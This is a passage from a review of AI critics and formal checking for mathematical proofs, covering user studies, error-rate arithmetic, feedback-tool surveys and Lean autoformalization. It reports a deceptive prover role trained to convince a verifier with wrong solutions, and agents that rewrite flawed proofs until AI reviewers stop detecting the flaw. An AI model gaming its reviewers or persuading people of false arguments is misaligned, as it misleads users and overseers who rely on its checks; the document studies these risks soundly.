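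The K2 Team preferred authors' corrections because planted errors can be unnatural. Xi and colleagues planted errors because authors' notes about withdrawn papers are often vague, so people have to read each paper to find the error, which limits the size of tests built from withdrawn papers.

A paper with a planted error may also contain errors that aren't on the list, however. Xi and colleagues used peer-reviewed papers so that few would contain serious mistakes of their own. But the AI Checker reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per NeurIPS paper from 2025, and if most of these were real, the papers in FLAWS probably contain several each. GPT-5 listed about 8.5 passages per paper. Some may have contained mistakes that were already in the paper, and each of those would have taken one of the ten places without counting as a success.

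## Helping people check long derivations

A critic is a useful checking aid if a person using it finds more real errors than the person or the critic would find alone, without taking too long. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of this for mathematics. Such a test would give people long derivations with known errors, show a critic's report to a random half of the people, and record the errors they found, the false alarms they accepted and the hours they spent. The closest controlled studies concern computer code, or short solutions that people read without a critic.

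### Controlled studies of people checking work

In the 2024 OpenAI trial by McAleese and colleagues, paid contractors reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Some worked alone, while others started from the critic's comments and could edit them. The assisted contractors wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. Compared with the critic by itself, the assisted contractors caught about as many bugs and reported fewer that did not exist.

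The people therefore mainly improved the critic's precision. If they had also searched the rest of the code as carefully as an unaided reviewer, they should have found some bugs the critic missed and ended with a clearly higher total. They did not, so either they found few extra bugs or they deleted about as many real ones from the critic's list. McAleese and colleagues also warn that an invented bug can lead a person into a mistake they would have avoided without it. The results may not carry over to proofs, because a reviewer can often test a suspected bug by running the program.

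In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied how people judge solutions to grade-school problems under time limits. They trained a model to write solutions that would convince a smaller verifier, rewarding correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its deceptive role. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the deceptive ones less accurately. The study tested solutions rather than critiques, but readers have to judge the argument in a critique too. A critic trained to satisfy another model could learn to mislead people in the same way, and meta-verification carries the same risk.

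An explanation may also add nothing for a reader who can already do the work. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge a model's answers to 40 competition problems, where half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight others with the model's reasoning. They judged 83.6% correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with the reasoning, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 150 judgements in each condition. Three language models that had to judge without doing any reasoning of their own improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the same explanations.

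The models had more to gain because they could hardly judge the answers alone. A mathematician checking a proof outside their own field may be in a similar position, but such a reader is also less likely to notice when the explanation is wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. Some remedies made people rely on the system less without helping them tell when to rely on it.

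The layout of a solution can make a larger difference. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, randomly assigned 125 people to one of four displays. Each person reviewed ten solutions to grade-school problems, decided whether each was correct and located any error. With plain text, people detected 73.5% of the errors and took 64.7 seconds per problem. With a diagram that linked each quantity to the ones it came from, they detected 85.6% and took 57.9 seconds.

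The study used no critic, and 450 of the 500 solutions in its collection contained a planted error, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. It does give a baseline for unaided reading. People missed about a quarter of the errors in plain-text solutions of only four to seven steps, and they would probably miss more in a derivation of sixty steps.

### A derivation with three errors

Suppose a derivation has 60 steps, three of which contain separate errors. A critic checks it once with 66% recall and 77% precision, the figures for GPT-5.5 when it checked AI-written research proofs module by module. On average it finds 3 × 0.66 = 1.98 errors. Since 77% of its flags mark real errors, it raises 1.98/0.77 = 2.57 flags, of which about 0.6 are false alarms. The remaining 1.02 errors are in the 57 or so steps it did not flag.

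If the critic doesn't flag a step, the chance that the step is wrong falls from 3/60 = 5% to 1.02/57.4 = 1.8%. But if the critic finds each error independently, it finds all three only 0.66³ = 29% of the time, so there is a 71% chance that the unflagged steps still contain at least one error. A checker who looks at these steps one by one, and correctly thinks that each is probably fine, can easily forget this.

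The time a critic saves depends on what the checker does after the critic has run. Suppose an unaided checker needs five minutes per step and notices 60% of the errors. Suppose also that the checker takes ten minutes to judge each flag and always judges it correctly.

| What the checker reads | Errors found | Errors left | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step, without a critic | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5 h |
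| Only the flagged steps | 2.0 | 1.0 | 26 min |
| The flagged steps, then the rest in half the usual time, noticing half as much | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2 h 49 min |
| The flagged steps, then the rest with the usual care | 2.6 | 0.4 | 5 h 13 min |

Reading only the flags works well for an author who wants to improve a draft, because it finds slightly more errors than a full reading in less than a tenth of the time. A referee who has to decide whether the theorem holds needs to check more than the flags, because on average one error is still in the text. The critic adds 13 minutes to the referee's work and removes about two thirds of the errors that would otherwise remain.

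The table's estimates are optimistic. A checker will sometimes reject a real flag or accept a false one, and judging a flag on step 40 may require reading a definition in step 3 and a lemma in step 12. The errors a critic misses may also be harder for people to notice. If the checker noticed only 30% of them, the careful reading in the last row would find 2.3 errors instead of 2.6.

#### When a critic makes a good checker worse

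Let p be the share of errors that a checker would find alone, r the critic's recall, and q the share of the errors in unflagged text that the checker still finds. With the critic, the checker finds more errors than before only if

r + (1 − r)q > p.

An expert who would find 80% of the errors alone has p = 0.8. With r = 0.66, if the expert relaxes so much that q drops below 0.14/0.34 = 0.41, they will find fewer errors with the critic than without it. If they read only the flags, they will find on average 2.0 of the three errors instead of 2.4. The checker with p = 0.6 will do no worse with the critic as long as its recall stays at 66%, but recall may be much lower on a new kind of derivation, and the checker cannot tell from the report whether it is.

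A checker with limited time can choose which unflagged steps to read first. The statement and the definitions deserve a full reading, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement will produce no flagged steps. The steps that many later ones depend on come next. Short claims that something follows by "standard arguments" also deserve suspicion, because the referees of First Proof often found gaps there.

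### Errors in text that a critic accepted

Studies of critics in use mostly report how many of the critics' flags experts confirmed, which measures precision. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times. An AI judge compared each of the 1,395 proofs with a classical human proof and looked for logical errors. A separate AI audit then checked for geometric contradictions, such as steps that place the same point in incompatible positions.

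The judge and the audit together flagged 29 proofs. Two of the paper's authors, both with mathematical training, reviewed all of them and confirmed 26 errors, a precision of 90%. They could see the AI's error analysis, which may have made them more likely to agree. The three flags they overturned concerned two propositions about square numbers. The classical proofs also cover cubes, so the judge treated their absence as a missing case, although the statements Claude had to prove mention only squares.

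Eleven of the 26 confirmed errors were in proofs that the judge had accepted, and only the geometric audit caught them. So the judge found at most 15 of the 26, or 58%. This is less surprising given its instructions to presume that a proof was valid unless a defect fitted one of a few listed types.

Nobody knows how many errors both checks missed. The experts read 18 unflagged proofs and found no errors, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could still be as high as 15%. All 18 came from the 371 proofs that took a different route from the classical one, so the experts sampled none of the more than 900 that took a similar route. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, avoided errors entirely. They base this on the AI checks raising no flags, since the experts did not review those models' proofs.

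#### Revising until the reviewers approve

A critic's approval is weaker evidence that a proof is correct when an author has revised the proof to obtain it, because of the "cognitive well" described earlier. In the derivation with three errors, the author might fix the two that the critic found and get a clean second report even though the third remains.

Google's AI co-mathematician makes this kind of revision routine. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI co-mathematician* as a workspace where AI agents pursue several lines of research for a mathematician. Each line ends in a written report, which several reviewer agents check for logic, references and code. The report is finished only when every reviewer approves it. If the agents can't satisfy the reviewers, the system marks the work as unfinished and alerts the user.

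Sometimes an agent can't repair a flawed argument and keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues call this relatively rare but give no rate, and say people may also find such arguments hard to untangle. In other cases the reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. Early users learned to recognize this and to trust the output less.

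A well-typeset report can add to false confidence, because mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with careful reasoning, and language models typeset well whether or not the reasoning is sound. The co-mathematician therefore labels its output as a working document and highlights passages where the review stalled. Readers learn more from these highlights than from a bare approval, because they can see which parts the agents struggled to agree on.

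A proof can be wrong even after several AI reviews find no errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in representation theory. GPT-6 Pro wrote the draft and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, but an AI referee called OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong in three more reviews. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. This example was presumably chosen because OSVerify succeeded, and it doesn't show how often OSVerify misses errors.

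Some authors deal with this by stating what nobody has checked. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) reports that its author spent about four days finding and repairing a proof with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a collaborator had Claude Opus 5 audit it twice. The paper treats agreement among the AI systems as a reason for further checking, and states that no person has finished checking the whole proof line by line. Human approval needs the same care. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) identifies no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results it covers, but warns that people have not independently reconstructed every proof.

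### Place, reason and counterexample

Judging a flag was assumed to take ten minutes in the example, but the actual time depends on what the critic writes. Suppose step 17 of a derivation reads "f(x) approaches a limit as x grows, because f′(x) tends to 0." If the flag gives only the step number, the checker has to find the fault. If the critic adds that a derivative tending to 0 doesn't guarantee a limit, the checker has a specific claim to test. If it also gives the counterexample ln x, which grows without bound although its derivative 1/x tends to 0, the checker can confirm the objection in seconds.

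A counterexample also makes many false alarms easier to dismiss. Suppose step 20 correctly claims that f is increasing because f′ is positive on the whole real line. The critic flags the step and gives −1/x as a counterexample, because it has a positive derivative but falls from 1 at x = −1 to −1 at x = 1. The checker only has to notice that −1/x is undefined at 0, so it doesn't meet the step's conditions. If the critic had flagged the step without giving a counterexample, the checker would have had to reprove the claim to be sure it was right.

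However, a checker who confirms the objection to step 17 still doesn't know whether the derivation fails. If an earlier step shows that f is increasing and bounded, f does approach a limit, and the author only has to change the reason given in step 17. Checkers who get used to seeing counterexamples might also be too quick to dismiss faults that have none, such as circular arguments.

The form of an AI check can affect how much it helps a human reviewer. In *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), Bui-Thanh describes asking an AI system to review his students' proof about numerical integration. It replied that the proof was rigorous and correct, which made him suspicious. He then asked it to check the algebra of each step, and he says the detailed answer greatly sped up his own review. He did not measure the time saved, and because the proof was correct, this case can't show whether the detailed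 check would have exposed an error.

The AI was more helpful with a general formula that the students had conjectured. Without being told to, it tried the case n = 3 and found that the formula failed. It then offered a corrected formula with the same confidence, but the correction was missing some factorials. A second AI system gave the right version. A checker should therefore test a critic's correction separately from its objection.

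Such a test can be short. Integrating by parts twice gives

∫₀¹ f(x) dx = f(1) − f′(1)/2! + ½ ∫₀¹ x² f″(x) dx.

For f(x) = x, the right side is 1 − 1/2 + 0 = 1/2, which is correct. Without the 2!, it would be 1 − 1 = 0. If a critic includes a small test like this with each repair, the checker doesn't have to repeat the algebra and can reject a repair that fails the test without reading further.

A reason can also help someone who already suspects the proof has a gap. Marc Lackenby used the AI co-mathematician on the open problem of whether every finite group has a description by generators and relations in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. A reviewer agent found a flaw in the system's proof. Lackenby read the objection, saw how to fill the gap, and kept the proof's strategy, which he thought very clever. After he generalized the result, a final AI review found two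 minor issues, which he corrected.

In this case, the critic found the gap and Lackenby knew how to close it. He thinks the system works best for users who know the field. But Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues chose this case as an example of success, and they report that other users found the system less effective.

A reason is also more useful when it contains new information. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the style of a model's explanations, language-model judges became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges improved when the rewritten explanations drew on a comparison with other attempts at the same problem, which could reveal inconsistencies. Similarly, a polite or well-organized critique may help less than one that reports a calculation.

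### Authors' ratings of feedback tools

The largest body of evidence from practice comes from surveys. In November 2025, Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to authors submitting to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Experimental Program* described it as a way to find technical mistakes before the submission deadline. Only the authors saw the feedback. Authors at ICML, a large machine learning conference, then got access to the tool, which reviewed more than 4,700 submissions across the two conferences.

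Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, report these survey results.

| Authors' answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

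The STOC respondents evidently distinguish helpful feedback from accurate feedback. If the same people answered both questions, at least 92.7 − 55.8 = 36.9% of them found the feedback helpful without finding most of it factual. That is a reasonable judgement for an author. One author reported that the tool found a bug that had gone unnoticed for months, and that fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages. Finding such a bug is worth reading several false objections, especially for someone who knows the proof well enough to dismiss them more quickly than a referee or a student could.

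The reported share of STOC authors who found the feedback helpful also varies. Google's first report, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025), gives 97%, but counts only authors who agreed to have their answers published. ICML's announcement gives 94%. More importantly, the responses from both conferences amount to less than a fifth of the submissions, and authors with a good experience may have been more likely to reply.

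The last row of the table comes closest to counting real errors, but it relies on the authors' own reports. It doesn't show how many errors the tool missed or whether the authors would have found the same ones without it. The difference between the conferences may come from the papers. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that authors at ICML, which is not a theory conference, may be less rigorous in their proofs.

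They tested PAT's recall separately, on 26 published papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. PAT found 26 of the errors (89.7%), while a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%). PAT divides a paper into segments, gives the difficult ones more computing time, and combines the reports at the end. This test used a newer model than the conference pilots, so the 89.7% doesn't apply to the feedback that the authors rated.

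Jayaram and colleagues conclude that authors who used PAT would have caught nearly all of these errors. That would require the authors to recognize the right objection among the others in the report, and no authors took part in the test. Jayaram and colleagues also don't say how many false objections the reports contained. In their own example of the danger, a model lists ten possible issues per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, so a person would read about 100 issues from ten runs to find, on average, one that matters. Their pipeline removes duplicates and searches the web for signs of invented theorems, but they acknowledge that it still sometimes rejects sound proofs.

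Surveys of AI peer review have the same limitation. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from a trial at the AAAI-26 conference. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, but they chose whether to answer and did not check the reviews against known errors.

Conferences are adopting the tools based on such ratings. In April 2026, NeurIPS (2026) cited positive feedback from STOC and ICML when it offered PAT to its own authors. Places in that programme were limited. A conference with limited places could assign them at random among the authors who apply. Referees who didn't know which papers had received feedback could then check a sample from both groups, and the difference in the number of errors would measure the tool's effect.

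## Formal proof checking compared with written critique

A critic's acceptance of a proof doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct. A proof assistant such as Lean can guarantee this, but only for a proof written in its formal language. Someone has to translate an informal proof first, and the guarantee doesn't cover the translation.

### How Lean checks a proof

A simple inequality and its proof take two lines in Lean:

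```
theorem two_mul_le (t : ℝ) : 2 * t ≤ 1 + t ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (t - 1)]
```

The statement before `:=` means that 2t is at most 1 + t² for every real number t. The proof after it uses the fact that (t − 1)² is never negative.

*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) explains that a statement in Lean is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore resembles checking that a program never passes a word to a function that requires a number. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Type checking rules out some errors that critics can miss. One flawed argument described earlier applied the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to numbers that might be negative. In Lean, the corresponding library theorem requires proofs that the numbers are nonnegative,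 which the flawed argument lacks.

People rarely write the whole expression themselves. They use tactics, commands that build it for them. The tactic `nlinarith` above searches for a way to derive the inequality from the fact in brackets. Other tactics split a goal into smaller ones. For example, applying the induction tactic to the claim that 0 + n = n for every natural number n leaves two goals, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1.

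Tactics are complicated programs and may contain bugs. But each one has to produce a complete expression called a proof term, which is then checked by a much smaller program called the kernel. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. Users also need to check that a proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain `sorry`, a keyword that makes Lean accept a claim without proof.

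Most Lean proofs build on mathlib, the language's main library of known results. In December 2024, Yang, Poesia and colleagues counted 82,847 definitions and 161,483 theorems in it.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a formal statement has a proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) As worded, the theorem is false for the empty set, which is compact but has no elements at which a function could attain a maximum. Mathematicians assume the set is nonempty, but a formal translation has to state this explicitly.

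If the translator forgets, the Lean statement is false and nobody can prove it, so the mistake will probably come to light. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In this version, two quantifiers have changed places:

```
theorem max_attained {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x :=
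  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

The intended theorem requires a single x at which the function's value is at least as large as every other value. This version allows a different x for each y, so setting x = y proves it, and the same proof would work for any function on any set. Lean accepts this version, and its name and hypotheses make it look like the intended theorem.

A reader can misread a formal statement even when its symbols are familiar. For example, Lean can prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, because it defines subtraction of natural numbers to give zero whenever the result would otherwise be negative.

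*Beyond Correctness* (2026), which is about automatically checking whether a result is new, lists cruder failures. An empty file compiles without errors, as does one that defines "congruent number" as `True`, which captures nothing of the concept. Another file contained a correct definition but no theorem, and another proved only half of the statement.

Software engineers have long had the same difficulty. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, whose developers needed many revisions to make the specification match the behaviour they intended.

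### Error rates of automatic translation

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models mistranslate statements into Lean. It tested them on 227 statements from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for preserving the meaning.

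An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search the library and read Lean's error messages, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the test of meaning. Human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but failed this test and confirmed errors in 54 of them, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong. The error messages helped the agent write code that compiled, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled as a result failed the test of meaning.

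With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed on 83% of the statements in a single attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 itself. A further review of the 54 translations by the two newer models that compiled but failed found translation errors in only 4, which suggests an overall error rate of about 1%.

The true rate is probably higher, because Claude Opus 5.5 helped review a set of translations that included its own, and the review didn't cover translations the judge had accepted. People who checked accepted translations by older systems found about 4% of them wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* reports that 19% of translations changed the meaning in a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, though it uses a different test.

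Research papers add another difficulty because they define new objects, and one wrong definition affects every theorem that uses it. *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier tests of faithfulness covered olympiad or undergraduate mathematics and left out definitions.

People sometimes disagree about what counts as a faithful translation, as they do about marking conventions for written proofs. Pairs of reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. One dispute concerned a map that sends x to (x, 1). The Lean statement specified that the map sends different elements to different places, but left out that it preserves multiplication, because the map's type already guarantees this. Two of the three reviewers rejected the translation.

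### A valid Lean proof of an invalid argument

Even when the statement is translated correctly, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof claims that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0,

because both factors are nonnegative. Both claims are false. At x = 0, the product is −1 but p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x < 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean was right to accept it, since the theorem is true. A critic that rejected the written proof would also be right.

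The same mismatch can occur in research. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. It also released a Lean version, which Bastounis and colleagues found differs from the paper. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean result uses m + 5. The Lean result is weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. In another place, both the bound and its proof differ.

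Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean version therefore supports the theorem, but mathematicians who want to reuse Lemma 8.6 as printed have to check it themselves.

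Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This rules out a method that always translates faithfully. The measured error rates are a better guide than this proof to how often a model will fail on ordinary papers.

Automatic translation can also hide missing steps. Lean rejects a proof with a gap, so people who formalize their own proofs have to address it. But a model translating the proof may fill the gap without mentioning it, as can happen in Pseudo-Formalization, leaving the written proof incomplete.

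### What a rejection means

A Lean rejection is much less informative than an acceptance because it means only that the code is not a proof. A sound step can fail because of a wrongly cited library result or a similar problem with Lean, as the audit of LeanPRM's training labels found.

If a Lean proof contained the false identity from the cosine example, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), Lean would report the line and the unproved goal. It could give a similar message for a true identity that the proof failed to establish, so the author would know where the error occurred but would still have to find the cause. A critic can explain that the identity fails at θ = 30°, but it might also report a nonexistent fault in a true identity.

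The two methods can work together here. A critic could propose θ = 30° as a counterexample, and Lean could confirm that the two sides differ there. This would prove the objection without formalizing the rest of the solution. It wouldn't work for objections without a counterexample, such as a missing justification.

Lean code is often a poor guide for a reader who wants to understand a proof. The one-line proof of 2t ≤ 1 + t² states the key fact but leaves the algebra to `nlinarith`, and long formal proofs contain many such lines. A written critique refers to the text the reader is trying to follow, though it isn't a full explanation either.

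### Cost and coverage

Written critique is cheap. In tests by Huang and colleagues, each reading of a competition proof by GPT-5-mini cost less than a cent. Formalization has usually required far more work. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another criticize them. The model then translated the accepted proofs into Lean, and a person only had to compare the premises and conclusions. Even so, they reported that formalization was taking much longer than expected and warned readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet.

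Models have since become faster at formalizing proofs. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and 17 hours to formalize and verify it. These figures don't include the time people need to compare the formal version with the paper.

#### A study of people using AI to formalize proofs

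*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tools help people write proofs in Lean. Seven participants with at least a basic knowledge of Lean each received six written proofs. They formalized three without AI and three with any tools they liked. An attempt counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

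Access to AI raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. The estimated effect on time was 7 extra minutes, but the interval runs from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes added, so the study can't show whether the tools save time.

The AI tools didn't make up for inexperience. The participant who left most of the work to them had little experience with Lean and solved only one problem. Most of the others wrote much of the code themselves and used AI to find library results or complete lines.

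Collins and colleagues also surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025. Of the 27 who gave a usable answer about their preferences, about 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but most wanted to keep control of the overall strategy. Among respondents who used AI at least sometimes, 73% complained that it was unreliable. The survey and the experiment both predate widespread use of coding agents that can run Lean and correct their own code, so they probably understate what current tools can do.

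#### What the library covers

If mathlib lacks a definition, someone has to write it and everything it depends on before Lean can check a theorem about it. Lean's own leaderboard for AI formalization therefore mainly accepts problems that can be stated with existing mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of additional setup. A critic can read a paper in any field, though it may misunderstand an unfamiliar definition.

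### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without them could have problems.

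Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated both the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

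At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 had no formalization. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

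The three withdrawals show that at least three manuscripts were wrong, but they don't give an error rate, because there is no sign that anyone has checked all the manuscripts. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would show how selective the collection is.

The Lean proofs don't make the manuscripts readable. Infobae reports that the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt described some of the texts as AI garbage. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

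Lean also can't show whether a result is new. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof. Experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

### Methods that combine the two

Several systems formally check parts of a written solution. They differ in which part of the work the user still has to trust.

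#### Step-by-step checks in Lean

Three systems from 2025 translate individual steps into Lean. Safe checks a language model's solution after the model has written it, HERMES checks steps while the model is still reasoning, and LeanTutor checks students' proofs and gives feedback in words. If Lean proves the translated step, the system treats the original as sound, so the result is only as reliable as the translation.

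In *LeanSide* (2026), which also checks students' proofs, experts judged 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as omitting a transpose so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. The Lean version wouldn't compile with the error in it, so the system kept revising the code until it compiled. This corrected the student's mistake, even though the system had been instructed to preserve mistakes.

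So the translation was least reliable on the steps that most needed checking. LeanSide also translates its Lean code back into English, which lets students compare it with the original step. This second translation was accurate in 36 of the 40 unfaithful cases, so a careful student could have noticed the mismatch.

*FaithSieve* instead has a language model judge whether each Lean statement matches the step. The judge scores several aspects, including whether the objects are the same and whether an implication runs in the right direction. A high average score can't make up for proving the converse or assuming the conclusion. This check should catch many bad translations, but it makes the Lean evidence depend on a model's reading of the proof.

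#### Theorem provers applied to reasoning chains

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MATP, which uses first-order logic instead of Lean. A language model translates the premises, reasoning steps and conclusion together. Vampire, an automated theorem prover, then tests each step by adding its negation to the premises and looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, the step follows from the premises. MATP also looks for a set of correct steps that together establish the conclusion.

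The main test used 10,830 answers that ten language models gave to logic puzzles. MATP scored more than 42 percentage points higher than prompted language models at judging individual steps. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the correct conclusion, although two of its steps introduced unsupported information and a third contradicted the premises.

Most of MATP's failures came from translation. If its verdict on the conclusion contradicts the known answer, MATP translates the problem again. This is reasonable for a benchmark but impossible for a new problem with no known answer. MATP also labels a step correct if it follows from the original premises, even if the stated reason is wrong. It therefore tests whether each claim is true in the puzzle, which is easier than checking the argument as written. The LogicGraph method described earlier is stricter because it checks each step against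 the premises it cites.

#### Typed proof sketches

In *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026), a language model writes an outline, called a typed sketch, that a program can read. Each part of the sketch states a goal, the facts it uses and a method, such as induction or splitting into cases. A small kernel turns each part into precise claims. For a split on condition c, it produces one claim that assumes c and one that assumes its negation.

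The kernel proves some of these claims itself and sends others to external solvers. A solver must return a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small program can check. If a claim fails, the kernel identifies the faulty part and the type of failure, such as a missing lemma or an unmet condition, and the language model rewrites only that part. This feedback resembles a critique but comes from a formal check.

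Users have to trust the kernel, the certificate checker and the program that translates claims into the solver's format, but not the language model or the solvers. Kommuru and colleagues identify the translation program as a common source of subtle errors. The method also starts from a formal theorem, so someone has to translate the statement correctly first.

Kommuru and colleagues report that ProofSketcher proved 92.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, compared with 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. These results need independent confirmation. They don't name the language model that wrote the sketches or explain how a kernel for first-order logic and integer arithmetic handles theorems stated in Lean's richer language.

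The table lists what a user of each method has to trust besides the formal checker.

| Method | What it checks | What the user has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, HERMES, LeanTutor, *LeanSide* | Single steps | The translation of each step |
| *FaithSieve* | Single steps | A model's judgement that the translation is faithful |
| MATP | Steps and the path to the conclusion | The translation of the whole problem |
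| ProofSketcher | A structured outline | The formal statement and the translation for solvers |
| Le Duc and Liberti | A complete Lean proof | A person's comparison of premises and conclusion |

Pseudo-Formalization uses the structure of a formal proof but no formal checker, so its users have to trust a language model to both rewrite and check the proof.

### Whether formal proof is enough

Some argue that machine-written mathematics needs formal proof because models can produce more text than people or critique models can reliably check. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company has not released the proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before its release.

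Suppose a proof of that length has ten steps per page, and the model gets 99.9% of them right. It would contain about 11 errors on average. If a critic caught 90% of the errors, about one would remain on average, and there would be a 68% chance of at least one. More checks would help only if they caught errors the first one missed. A complete Lean proof would contain no such errors, however long it was. Persuasive writing also can't make Lean accept a flawed proof, which matters when a model has revised its proof until a critic approved it.

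Yang, Poesia and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI for mathematics needs formal reasoning, which they described as a complement to informal reasoning. One of their main reasons was that models working in ordinary language had succeeded mostly at high-school problems. That reason is out of date, since DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level on olympiad proofs using a critic that writes its critiques in ordinary language. Their other main reason, that proofs are hard to verify and language models write plausible false steps, still holds.

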